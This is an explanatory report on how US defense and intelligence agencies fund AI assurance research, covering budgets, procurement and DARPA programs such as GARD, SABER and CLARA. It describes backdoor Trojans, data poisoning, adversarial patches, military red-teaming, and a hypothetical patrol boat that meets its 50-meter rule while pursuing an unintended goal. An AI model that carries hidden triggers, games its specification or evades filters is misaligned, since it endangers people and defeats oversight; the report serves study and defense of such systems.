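# Defense and Intelligence Agencies as Funders of AI Assurance Research

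## What is AI assurance, and which defense and intelligence agencies pay for it?

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system will behave as required in the conditions where people will use it. US defense and intelligence agencies have paid for research on it for about a decade. They want AI systems that pick out objects in images, steer vehicles and sort intelligence, but systems that do this well in the laboratory can fail badly outside it. Universities, companies and nonprofit laboratories do most of the research.

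Some people expect defense and intelligence funding for AI assurance research to survive changes of government better than civilian science funding does, because both parties support national-security budgets. They expect it to be politically resilient, meaning that a program's money, staff and scope change little when control of government or its priorities change. Whether it is resilient depends a good deal on which agencies buy the research and how they get their money.

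### Assurance in one case

Suppose the Navy wants to know whether a small uncrewed patrol boat will always stay at least 50 meters from other vessels. A neural network uses camera images to label what is ahead (a buoy, a fishing boat, open water), and ordinary control software steers around obstacles. An engineer cannot answer the Navy's question by inspecting the network, because its behavior comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules that a person wrote.

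The obvious way to test the boat is to run it and count its failures. Suppose it meets 300 vessels and keeps its distance every time. If the true failure rate were 1 percent per encounter, the chance of no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So the trial supports a claim of "below 1 percent" with roughly 95 percent confidence. In general, *n* encounters without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence, so a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 encounters needs about 300,000 without a failure. This holds only if the trial encounters resemble the later ones, so 300 passes in summer daylight are poor evidence of how the boat will perform in fog.

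Assurance researchers look for evidence that is cheaper or stronger than this. They might prove something about part of the system, for example that the steering software always keeps the boat clear of another vessel if the network's estimate of that vessel's position is right to within ten meters. *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a standing call for research proposals issued by DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, describes such techniques as the preferred way to get resilient software. It calls them "formal methods", meaning mathematically rigorous ways of producing a program along with "machine-checkable evidence" that the program does what it should and nothing that it should not. The proof about the boat still depends on the ten-meter assumption, so engineers might add a monitor that compares live images with the training data and stops the boat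 when the two look too different. The boat's "assurance case" consists of the claim, the proof, the trial record, the monitor and the conditions under which they all hold. This work is usually called assured autonomy when it concerns machines that act on their own, such as vehicles and aircraft, and especially those with learned components.

Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for checking whether a particular system works, in the laboratory and in realistic use. It supplies some of the evidence for an assurance case. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. For the boat, this would mean having ordinary sailors use it in an exercise at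 sea, then judging how well it worked. Assurance researchers would instead ask how to reach a trustworthy judgment with fewer sea trials, and they might deliver a paper or a piece of software that works for other boats too.

Security deals with people who want the boat to fail. Much of it, such as preventing stolen passwords and hijacked radio links, has little to do with AI. It overlaps with assurance in adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. An opponent might paint a pattern on a hull that causes the network to report open water. Worse, someone might have planted a Trojan, or backdoor, in the network before the Navy received it. A Trojan is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A boat with a Trojan could pass all 300 trials and then steer into any vessel that flies a certain flag.

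Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend, including when the system is highly capable. Ordinary assurance takes the requirement as given. If the boat has learned that it finishes its patrols sooner by herding fishing crews off their grounds, always from 51 meters away, then even flawless evidence that it obeys the 50-meter rule will not reveal the problem. The two fields overlap when the requirement is about the system's goals. Evidence that a capable system is not pursuing something other than its task would count as both assurance and alignment work. Alongside "assured" AI, DARPA's 2026 call lists an aim to reduce "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests," but that one sentence does not commit any money.

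### Who funds research and who tests

DARPA, its intelligence counterpart IARPA, and the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force fund research. The Defense Department's operational test office only oversees and judges tests. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office mainly works to get AI into use, but also buys some assurance tools.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, created in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) DARPA has six technical offices and an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026. The office most relevant to AI assurance is the Information Processing Techniques Office. It was called the Information Innovation Office until May 2026 (DARPA, 2026), so older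 documents on AI assurance use that name.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies, as DARPA does for the military. IARPA's *Our Mission* presents DARPA as its model. IARPA dates from 2007 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. ODNI now places it within an office for economic security and emerging technologies. IARPA passes its results to agencies that might use them and deploys nothing itself. The government publishes total intelligence spending but not IARPA's budget, so its size is hard to state.

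The Office of Naval Research, which Congress established within the Department of the Navy in 1946, is the oldest of the service offices. It manages roughly $3 billion a year and employs about 1,100 scientists, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy research chief* (2026), and its work runs from basic science to prototypes at sea. Its current strategy lists 63 research areas (Office of Naval Research, 2026), two of which bear directly on assurance. One is "Adversarial AI and Autonomy," and the other combines modeling and simulation with testing, verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it serves its purpose).

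The Army Research Office, part of the Army Research Laboratory, is the Army's main channel for basic research done outside the Army, according to the laboratory's *Army Research Office to launch academic initiative for sensitive, high-impact research* (2026). The Air Force Office of Scientific Research has the same job for the Air Force. It became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory's new Foundational Technology Directorate under the reorganization described in the laboratory's *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026). In fiscal 2025, the Army committed $494 million to basic research, the Navy $660 million and the Air Force $958 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation*. Those sums cover every science and include the services' own laboratories,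 so AI assurance can only be a small part of them.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) grew out of a joint AI center that the Defense Department set up in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), its head reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and has since reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO's *Organization* states that the office's mission is to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI, and reports that its generative AI service has a million users. The office also does some assurance work. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of one of its budget lines, includes plans for new tools for AI assurance, safety and performance testing in fiscal 2025 and 2026.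 These tools are for the department's own use, unlike the work of a research program open to universities.

The Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether weapons and equipment work in the field. The director needs Senate confirmation, may take views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval, and must report to Congress every year. Federal law keeps the office independent of the officials who buy weapons and gives the director no responsibility for developmental testing, the engineering tests done while a system is still being developed. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had 45 authorized civilian positions in January 2026, about half the number before a 2025 reorganization, and 173 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2025.

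### How DARPA and IARPA buy research

DARPA and IARPA both build their research around program managers, technical experts who join for a few years, run one or more programs and leave. They typically serve less than five years at DARPA, according to its *Program Managers*, and three to five at IARPA, although a post that ODNI advertised in 2026 had a cap of three. Applicants for that post had to pitch a new program in two pages by answering a set of questions that both agencies use, named after George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s. The questions cover what the applicant is trying to do, how people do it now and with what limitations, what is new in the approach, and how much the program will cost and how long it will take. The last is about the "mid-term and final exams." DARPA's *Structured for innovation* lists eight questions and says that every program has to start from them.

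The agency then issues a public call for proposals, called a broad agency announcement. Some calls describe a single program in detail. Others, such as the June 2026 call from DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, cover a whole office's interests and stay open for a year. Under that call, a research team first sends a short abstract, ideally after discussing the idea with a program manager. Government reviewers discard abstracts that are generic or lack originality or operational realism. They judge the rest on technical comprehension, technical ability and cost, in that order. Only invited teams may submit a full proposal. DARPA excludes work that would only slightly improve on what exists.

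A typical program then pays several teams to work on the same problem with different methods, and a separate group to test what they build. For the patrol boat, the test group might withhold a set of harbor recordings from the teams and score every team's monitor on them. Independent testing matters more in assurance than in most fields, because a team that designs its own test can easily, without meaning to, choose one that its method passes. ODNI's posting makes managers responsible for rigorous test criteria, short- and long-term milestones, and "robust independent assessments." Teams that miss their milestones risk losing their funding when the next phase begins.

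DARPA and IARPA plan from the start for their research programs to end. DARPA's *Our Research* (2016) describes an agency with about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs. The programs lasted three to five years on average, and DARPA moved the money to other priorities when they finished. IARPA's *Organization* (2013) also gives a length of three to five years and adds that IARPA "does not institutionalize programs."

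IARPA has also been trying quicker methods. In April 2026, it released five AI-focused efforts under a new "Emerging Technology Accelerator" framework (IARPA, 2026). It has also opened a Solutions Marketplace, which accepts submissions on a rolling basis until the end of July 2027. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a stock of vetted proposals, with a special focus on cyber and AI security, from which several agencies can make awards without starting a new competition. This looks closer to buying products that companies have nearly finished than to commissioning research from scratch.

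The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds research across the sciences, by contrast mostly lets researchers propose their own questions. Outside scientists review the proposals, and NSF staff use the reviews to choose among them. Grantees report on their progress and publish, but they don't have to pass a common test, and they can usually follow a project that takes an unexpected turn. NSF's method suits slow or unfashionable questions. DARPA's concentrates money on one problem and yields results that outsiders can compare, but it depends heavily on one manager's judgment and tenure. The service research offices fall between the two. They award many ordinary grants to individual professors, but their program officers have more freedom than NSF's to pick the topics.

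### From budget request to award

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1. Each year, the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then sets its own figures in appropriations acts, and the spending it passes into law is the enacted budget. Headlines often report requested amounts that differ from what Congress later enacts, so claims about cuts or growth depend on which figures are used. DARPA's enacted budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the request for fiscal 2027 is $5.039 billion.

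Defense has its own appropriations act, one of 12 regular ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). NSF's money comes from a different act, which also covers the Commerce and Justice departments and NASA. Different subcommittees write the two bills, and within its own bill NSF competes for money with programs such as rockets and federal prisons, while DARPA competes with ships and aircraft. The defense act also contains most intelligence spending. The two budgets are not completely separate, because Congress also bargains over how much goes to defense and how much to everything else. Congress can also add money outside the annual acts. A 2025 law provided $156.2 billion for defense over several years, of which the Defense Department planned to spend $37 billion on research, development and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense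 Primer* (2026).

Congress often misses the October deadline. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level, until a full budget passes. A continuing resolution normally bars agencies from starting new activities. This particularly affects DARPA and IARPA, whose work depends on starting new programs. Existing programs continue, but new ones may have to wait. Once the full budget is law, the agencies sign contracts and grants. Budget officials call the sums the agencies have legally committed "obligations."

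Defense Department budget documents sort research and development into eight codes, based on how close the work is to use. The right-hand column below shows where work on the imaginary patrol boat might fall.

| Code | Official name | The patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | A theorem about when neural networks fail on unfamiliar images |
| 6.2 | Applied research | A failure monitor for ship images, tried in the laboratory |
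| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | The monitor running on a test boat |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | A prototype boat in realistic conditions |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering the boat for production |
| 6.6 | Management support | Running the test range |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrading boats already in service |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | A trial of one budget line for all the boat's software |

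The department calls the first three codes science and technology, and nearly all assurance research falls under them. In fiscal 2025, they received $18.9 billion, or 13 percent, of the $143.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation. Upgrades to systems in service (6.7) received $51.8 billion. The operational test office's money counts under 6.6, so the science and technology total can't be used to judge how well testing is funded.

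### How much reaches universities

The latest official figures on who receives the research money come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. They are preliminary and count obligations for fiscal 2025.

| Recipient | Basic research | Applied research |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | $1,353 million (45%) | $1,368 million (17%) |
| Companies | $1,044 million (35%) | $2,343 million (28%) |
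| Federal agencies and their laboratories | $343 million (11%) | $3,279 million (40%) |
| Federally funded research centers | $69 million (2%) | $782 million (10%) |
| Nonprofit organizations | $181 million (6%) | $416 million (5%) |
| Recipients abroad | $24 million (1%) | $38 million (under 1%) |
| Total | $3,014 million | $8,226 million |

In total, universities received $2.7 billion of $11.2 billion, or 24 percent. That probably overstates what reaches professors and students, because the count includes University Affiliated Research Centers. These are large laboratories, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, that work mainly for the government and do a lot of secret work.

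The agencies also differ in how much of their research money goes to universities. Universities got more than half of the Army's and the Navy's basic research money but 38 percent of the Air Force's. At DARPA they got $485 million of the $2.1 billion for basic and applied research, while companies got $1.2 billion. A professor who works on AI assurance may depend on DARPA even though universities receive a fairly small part of what it spends.

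University computer science as a whole depends considerably on the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service put the department's share of federal funding for university research in computer and information sciences at 46 percent. Few universities could replace that money quickly if the department changed its terms.

One of those terms is how openly the work can be shared. Universities generally want to do fundamental research, which is meant for open publication and is therefore normally free of security controls. Other projects may involve controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but can be shared only under government rules. Applicants to DARPA's 2026 call state which kind of work they think they are proposing, but the government has "sole discretion" to decide.

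## What have DARPA's assurance programs produced?

DARPA's assurance programs have produced mostly methods and free software. These let engineers prove limited but useful things about machines with learned components, stop such a machine when the proof no longer applies, and measure how well a model withstands attack. The programs do not seem to have produced a general defense against attack, or a proof that covers everything a camera might see.

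Assured Autonomy and GARD started before large language models dominated the field, and their main results are several years old. SABER and CLARA are current. DARPA has also funded several related programs. Explainable AI, which began in 2017, paid for models that could explain their outputs to users. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning to make autonomous systems more reliable, according to ExecutiveBiz's *4 Teams Chosen for New DARPA Program to Build Trustworthy AI Systems*. AI Quantified (AIQ) concerns mathematical guarantees about what a model can do, and Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON) concerns robots that run on large general-purpose models.

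### Assured Autonomy

In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program aimed at driverless vehicles and drones (DARPA, 2017). According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, safety standards at the time mostly assumed that a person stayed in control and that a machine stopped learning once it entered service. The program instead proposed "continual assurance," in which engineers make a provisional safety case during design, then monitor and revise it for as long as the machine and its surroundings keep changing.

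One test problem was an aircraft that taxis using a camera. The version below is much simpler than the real one, and all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the aircraft must never get more than 5 meters from the centerline of the taxiway. Once a second, a neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line. Assume for now that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 meter. The steering software then moves the aircraft back toward the line by half the estimated distance, and wind and tires can push it as much as 0.2 meters either way.

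If the aircraft is 3 meters off, the estimate lies between 2 and 4 meters, so the software moves it back by 1 to 2 meters. One second later, allowing for wind, it is between 0.8 and 2.2 meters off. In general, an aircraft at most *d* meters off will be at most 0.5*d* + 0.7 meters off one second later. Starting from 3 meters, this maximum falls to 2.2, then 1.8, then 1.6, and approaches 1.4. The positions the aircraft could occupy at a given moment are its "reachable set," which here shrinks every second and stays far inside the 5-meter limit. This holds for every taxi run that starts within 3 meters of the line, including runs that no trial has covered.

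The network's estimate affects the steering, which moves the aircraft and changes the next image. Closed-loop verification checks this whole cycle together. Engineers can also use it to work out how accurate the network has to be. If the error can reach *E* meters, the aircraft settles within *E* + 0.4 meters of the line, so this design tolerates errors of up to 4.6 meters. A real aircraft also has a speed, a heading and a turning radius, so software has to compute the reachable set, which it usually overestimates to stay on the safe side.

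The hard part is verifying the 1-meter assumption. For a small network, software can do this by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the brightnesses of two pixels. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a guaranteed range for the final estimate.

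This has two problems. First, the ranges always contain the true answer but can be wider than necessary. If the network in effect subtracts *a* from itself, the true answer is zero, but software that tracks only ranges allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates over many layers, and the guaranteed range can become too wide to be useful. The second problem, which seems harder to fix, is that nobody can write down which combinations of pixels count as "a taxiway at dusk with rubber marks on it." Engineers can prove the bound for small variations on particular images, but they need tests for everything else.

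So they add a monitor that works while the aircraft moves. The steering software uses its last estimate and the movement it commanded to predict the next estimate, which should be half of the last one, give or take 2.2 meters (two errors of up to 1 meter each, plus the wind). If the last estimate was 2 meters, the next should lie between −1.2 and 3.2, where a minus sign means the other side of the line. An estimate of 6 shows that one of the assumptions has failed, most likely the one about the network. The monitor then hands control to a simple fallback that stops the aircraft. The aircraft was at most 3 meters off the line when the alarm came, so if it takes 2 seconds to stop and drifts by at most 0.5 meters a second, it ends up within 4 meters of the line.

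This monitor catches sudden failures and can miss slow ones. If a moving patch of sunlight pulled the estimate another meter from the truth every second, each estimate would look consistent with the one before, and the aircraft could leave the taxiway without an alarm. An assurance case should make such gaps visible:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays within 3 meters if the network errs by at most 1 meter | Proof | The model of wind and tires is inaccurate |
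| The network errs by at most 1 meter | Proofs for small changes to images, tests for the rest | The tests left out some conditions |
| The monitor catches larger errors | Proof for sudden errors, tests for gradual ones | The estimate drifts slowly |
| The aircraft stops within 4 meters of the line | Braking tests | The taxiway is icy |

Continual assurance means keeping such a table up to date. For example, if the monitor stops the aircraft far more often in winter than in summer, the second row needs new evidence.

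The first phase ended with tests after 18 months of research. DARPA reported in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) that teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on the taxiing problem, first in simulation and then on a small test aircraft. They used a Berkeley toolkit called VerifAI during design and an "eyes-closed" safety kernel during operation. In the live exercise, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the camera feed was noisy or obscured, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

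Researchers at HRL Laboratories used mathematical reasoning to identify the circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use. They confirmed in simulation that those circumstances led to unsafe behavior, then put their tools on a Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle whose laser scanner had to separate ground from obstacles. The method met the mathematical properties the team had set for it. It also performed better than a baseline system, although people often expect verified software to perform worse. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a map. The vehicle completed the inspection in one mission, when it would typically take several.

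DARPA's account is encouraging, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the failure rates, so it shows little more than that the technologies worked in demonstrations. Sandeep Neema, then the program's manager, said they were not ready for real-world use. The second phase was supposed to cover more hazards and make the methods cope better with changing surroundings. The Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E) was following the program by May 2022, when it published a profile titled *Assured Autonomy*.

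### GARD

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) dealt with deliberate attempts to fool AI systems, which the taxiing example leaves out. When DARPA (2019) launched the program, the standard example was a visually altered stop sign that a person could easily understand but a self-driving car's software read as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out a 48-month program in three phases, starting around December 2019. It asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that work against whole classes of attack, and a realistic way to test those defenses. DARPA refused to fund defenses against single attacks. It didn't set the size of awards in advance, but Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

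DARPA described the field at the time as an arms race that the defenders were losing. Suppose a team protects an image classifier by blurring every picture first, which wipes out the faint alterations in known attacks. The defense will work very well against those attacks, but an attacker who learns about the blur can prepare for it. The team has only tested the defense against people who don't know it exists. Many early defenses failed in roughly this way because their designers had built and tested them against particular attacks.

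Keeping a model secret did not help much either, because an alteration that fools one model often fools another, so an attacker may not need any access to the target. DARPA pointed out that this defeats defenses that only hide the model. Protecting the digital image from tampering also does not stop an attacker from putting a sticker on the physical sign.

DARPA considered one existing method, adversarial training, promising. Developers train the model on altered inputs until it classifies them correctly. This protects against every alteration below a chosen size, whichever attack produced it, but the protection depends on how developers choose to measure size. A model trained to withstand faint changes across a whole picture is not guaranteed to withstand a sticker, which completely changes a small area. The training was also slow. GARD used this method as the baseline for new defenses to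 beat.

A government evaluator designed the scenarios, and a separate team, which could not also build defenses, built the testbed. The scenarios were to get harder, moving from single sensors to several of the same kind, then to combinations such as video with sound. Attackers would have limited knowledge of the model in some tests and full knowledge in others, and every phase would include at least one test in the physical world. Some attacks altered the input during use. Others corrupted the training data, which can also plant a Trojan, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI program.

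Two scores measured success. In a made-up example, a classifier is right 90 percent of the time normally and 10 percent of the time under attack. The baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 40 percent, and a new defense raises it to 70 percent. The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers: (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. The second is the new defense's recovery divided by the baseline's: (70 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 2. These results would have roughly met the second-phase goals for images, which were 0.7 and 2. The final goals were 0.95 and 3.

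Even a perfect defense, one that brought accuracy back to 90 percent, would get a second score of only 80/30 in this example, or about 2.7. The final goal was therefore out of reach wherever the baseline already worked this well. For sound and video the final goal was 100, which a team could reach only if the baseline recovered less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. A high score would have depended as much on a weak baseline as on a strong new defense. DARPA did warn about a related problem, that a small gap between normal accuracy and accuracy under attack can result from a weak attack as well as from a good defense.

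A more serious limitation was that GARD relied only on published attacks, and DARPA told teams not to invent new ones to advance their research. The testbed team would add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to the scenarios. This was sensible in that it kept a defensive program from producing new attacks and made results comparable. But a defense that survives every published attack may still fail as soon as someone designs an attack specifically for it.

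The tools are the clearest result. DARPA's *GARD* lists four resources that researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research made available to everyone:

- Armory is a testbed that runs defenses against known attacks under conditions that other researchers can repeat. Researchers can also change a scenario to see whether a defense still holds, according to DARPA (2021).
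- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is a software library that Armory uses. It covers evasion (altered inputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out what was in the training data). The last two go beyond GARD's own subject.
- APRICOT is a collection of photographs of real-world patches that are meant to confuse object detectors.
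- Google's self-study materials contain "test dummies," each of which represents a common idea for a defense, so that people can practice evaluating them.

The program's manager told ExecutiveGov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers see how their ideas work and avoid common mistakes that weaken their defenses. ART does include defenses, but most of these tools are for testing whether defenses work. They fall well short of the general protection that DARPA asked for in 2019, though they may have been more useful to build when so many researchers wrongly believed their defenses worked. In March 2024, DARPA transferred defensive technology from GARD to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

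### SABER

GARD excluded attacks on military systems, and its scenarios did not imitate any particular one. It therefore did not show whether the attacks in the research literature would work on a real vehicle in a field, with changing light, a moving camera and an attacker who cannot log in to the system. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is DARPA's attempt to find out. Researchers have mostly tested attacks in tightly controlled conditions, so the security risks of military AI in use "remain largely unknown," according to DARPA's *SABER*.

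The product of DARPA's SABER program is a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. Such teams have long tested the Defense Department's computer networks, but the department has no established process for testing AI in the same way. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model." An attacker might also target the sensors, the data links, the training data or the surroundings.

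DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, divides the work among three groups. Contractors supply attack tools and combine them into one toolkit. Existing research projects lend their vehicles. A government team, possibly with staff from national laboratories and university-affiliated centers, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. The program includes attacks that manipulate the AI into steering a vehicle badly, but not attacks that take over the steering directly, because ordinary security testing already covers those.

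DARPA's SABER program has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail their missions. The ground vehicle comes from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, and carries cameras and a laser scanner. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, and it will work with different amounts of information about the target to see how much access matters, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It starts without credentials or a copy of the model.

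The red team's score rises when an attack does more harm, takes less time or costs less:

score = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the share of normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, *T* and *C* are the attack's time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *w*'s are weights that depend on the exercise. DARPA aims for a score 40 percent above the starting level by the ninth month of each exercise.

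Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the vehicle at first keeps 80 percent of its speed, and time and cost are both 0.6. The denominator is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, for a score of about 1.43. If better attacks cut the vehicle to 40 percent of its speed, the denominator falls to 0.5 and the score rises to 2, which is 40 percent higher. The red team could reach the same score with the vehicle still at 80 percent by cutting time and cost to 0.2 each. Both results matter to a commander, since an enemy will actually use an attack that is cheap and quick. But they call for different responses, so readers of SABER's results will want the three components as well as the score.

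The score also measures only attacks. A good result for the red team shows that the vehicle is vulnerable, but DARPA does not ask for repairs in its call. SABER can improve assurance only if the people who build and buy these systems act on its findings. That is presumably why its partners include the operational test office, U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which Bastian named in the same interview.

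The known awards are modest. BAE Systems received $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's contract of February 2026 is worth up to $4.7 million (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*). Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May for work on physical attacks and on evaluation software. All three lead contractors are companies. A lead contractor needs cleared managers and facilities, which rules out many university groups. DARPA also expects some of the work to be classified as Secret, which limits what anyone can publish.

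No exercise results appear to be public. DARPA published the call in March 2025, and the first contracts came almost a year later. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise runs from about June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise ends in late 2027. The targets are systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so some may be in use before the red team finishes testing them.

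### CLARA

SABER looks for weaknesses in existing systems. CLARA, or Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, is a basic research program on building systems that people can check from the start. It relies on automated reasoning, an older branch of AI in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show every step. Automated reasoning is easier to check than machine learning, whose mistakes are hard to trace, but it works in far fewer areas.

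According to DARPA's *CLARA*, the industry's usual way of combining learning and reasoning is to "tack" a reasoning tool onto a large language model, which gives only limited assurance. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), CLARA's manager, Benjamin Grosof, used the example of a targeting system that must not choose a target too close to a school bus. In a tacked-on design, a neural network picks the target and a separate rule checker may reject it. Grosof wants the rules inside the learned model. According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a tacked-on system sends requests to an outside reasoner, while CLARA's models would use reasoning both when they learn and when they produce an answer. Each answer would then come with a proof that a specialist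 in the subject could follow.

Such a proof assumes that the system's information is correct. If the camera network has mistaken the school bus for a truck, a valid proof that the target is permitted may still lead to a terrible result. This is the same as the 1-meter problem in the taxiing example. One prospective applicant raised a version of it, saying that guarantees about probabilities are only as good as the probabilities the learned model supplies. The applicant also asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before the system may accept a school bus within an attack target. DARPA answered that the systems should also report how trustworthy their probabilities are, for example with upper and lower bounds. Those bounds would help an operator who reads them, but they don't settle where the threshold should lie, and the system still needs a way to calculate them.

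The other difficulty is computation. Six hundred yes-or-no statements have 2^600 possible combinations, a 181-digit number, and a fully general model would need a probability for each. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of 10, the model needs only 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 probabilities. Grosof presented such structure as the way to make reasoning fast. It works only when the groups are independent, and the parts of a battlefield or a supply chain often aren't. When an applicant objected that the structure is usually unknown, DARPA agreed that learning it would be one of the program's challenges but denied that this must make the computation unmanageable.

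CLARA has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop new combinations of learning and reasoning and release them as open-source software. Teams in the second build a library that makes these combinations work together. The first phase lasts 15 months and an optional second phase lasts 9, with up to $2 million per project, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The limit applies to each winning team and includes computing costs.

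The tests are demanding. In the first phase, a team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of reasoning. The output must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing method. In the second phase, the team must add a third component, and training must also stay fast as problems grow and use less data than existing methods. Each team proposes its own subject and comparison, which an independent group then checks, so teams have some room to choose a convenient problem. Two hackathons partly address this by giving all the teams in the first area the same scenarios, but winning one earns about $30,000 out of a possible $2 million.

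Grosof's evidence that the idea can work includes a 2015 pilot on a Federal Reserve banking rule, in which a rule-based system checked compliance about 1,000 times faster than existing practice, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. However, the existing practice was essentially manual, and banking regulations are already written as rules. The pilot shows how useful automated reasoning can be under favorable conditions, but CLARA has to extend it to images, sensor readings and language.

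DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to June 22, 2026. On that schedule, the first phase ends in September 2027. Neither a list of winning teams nor any results seem to be public.

### Use outside the military and on large models

Civilians can use these programs' results, but it is much harder to show that they do. Assured Autonomy's tools have a public website and GARD's testbed is on GitHub, so any company or student can download them. Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Intel, IBM and Google all had people working on one program or the other, and some of what they learned has probably ended up in commercial work. But a demonstration on a small Boeing test aircraft falls far short of what certifying an airliner requires. ART is probably the best example of civilian use, but it began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, so DARPA can take credit only for improving it. The best-documented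 transfer was to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is part of the Defense Department.

Of these results, the proofs about networks apply least well to today's large models. The taxiing proof works because the requirement is a number, 5 meters, and the network estimates a number. No comparable formula defines a truthful answer or a sensible business plan. Also, when software calculates the range of values a network can produce, the result is wider than the true range. This error grows with the size of the network, and large language models have billions of parameters.

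Putting a verified program around the network carries over to language models much better. A company can let a language model propose payments while a short, verified program refuses any payment above $500. The proof is about the short program, so it holds however large or strange the model is. But the program prevents only harms that someone has written down as a rule, so it would allow a thousand payments of $499. Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs carry over only partly. Images from a taxiing aircraft's camera should resemble those used in training, so an unfamiliar image is a good reason to stop. People use language models for requests that nobody has made before, so unfamiliarity is a weaker reason to stop one.

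GARD's defenses were for images, sound and video, and they reveal little about how to defend a chatbot. But its lesson about testing applies to chatbots almost unchanged. A filter that blocks a list of known harmful prompts may fail against someone who can watch how it responds and try again, so developers need to test it against people who know how it works.

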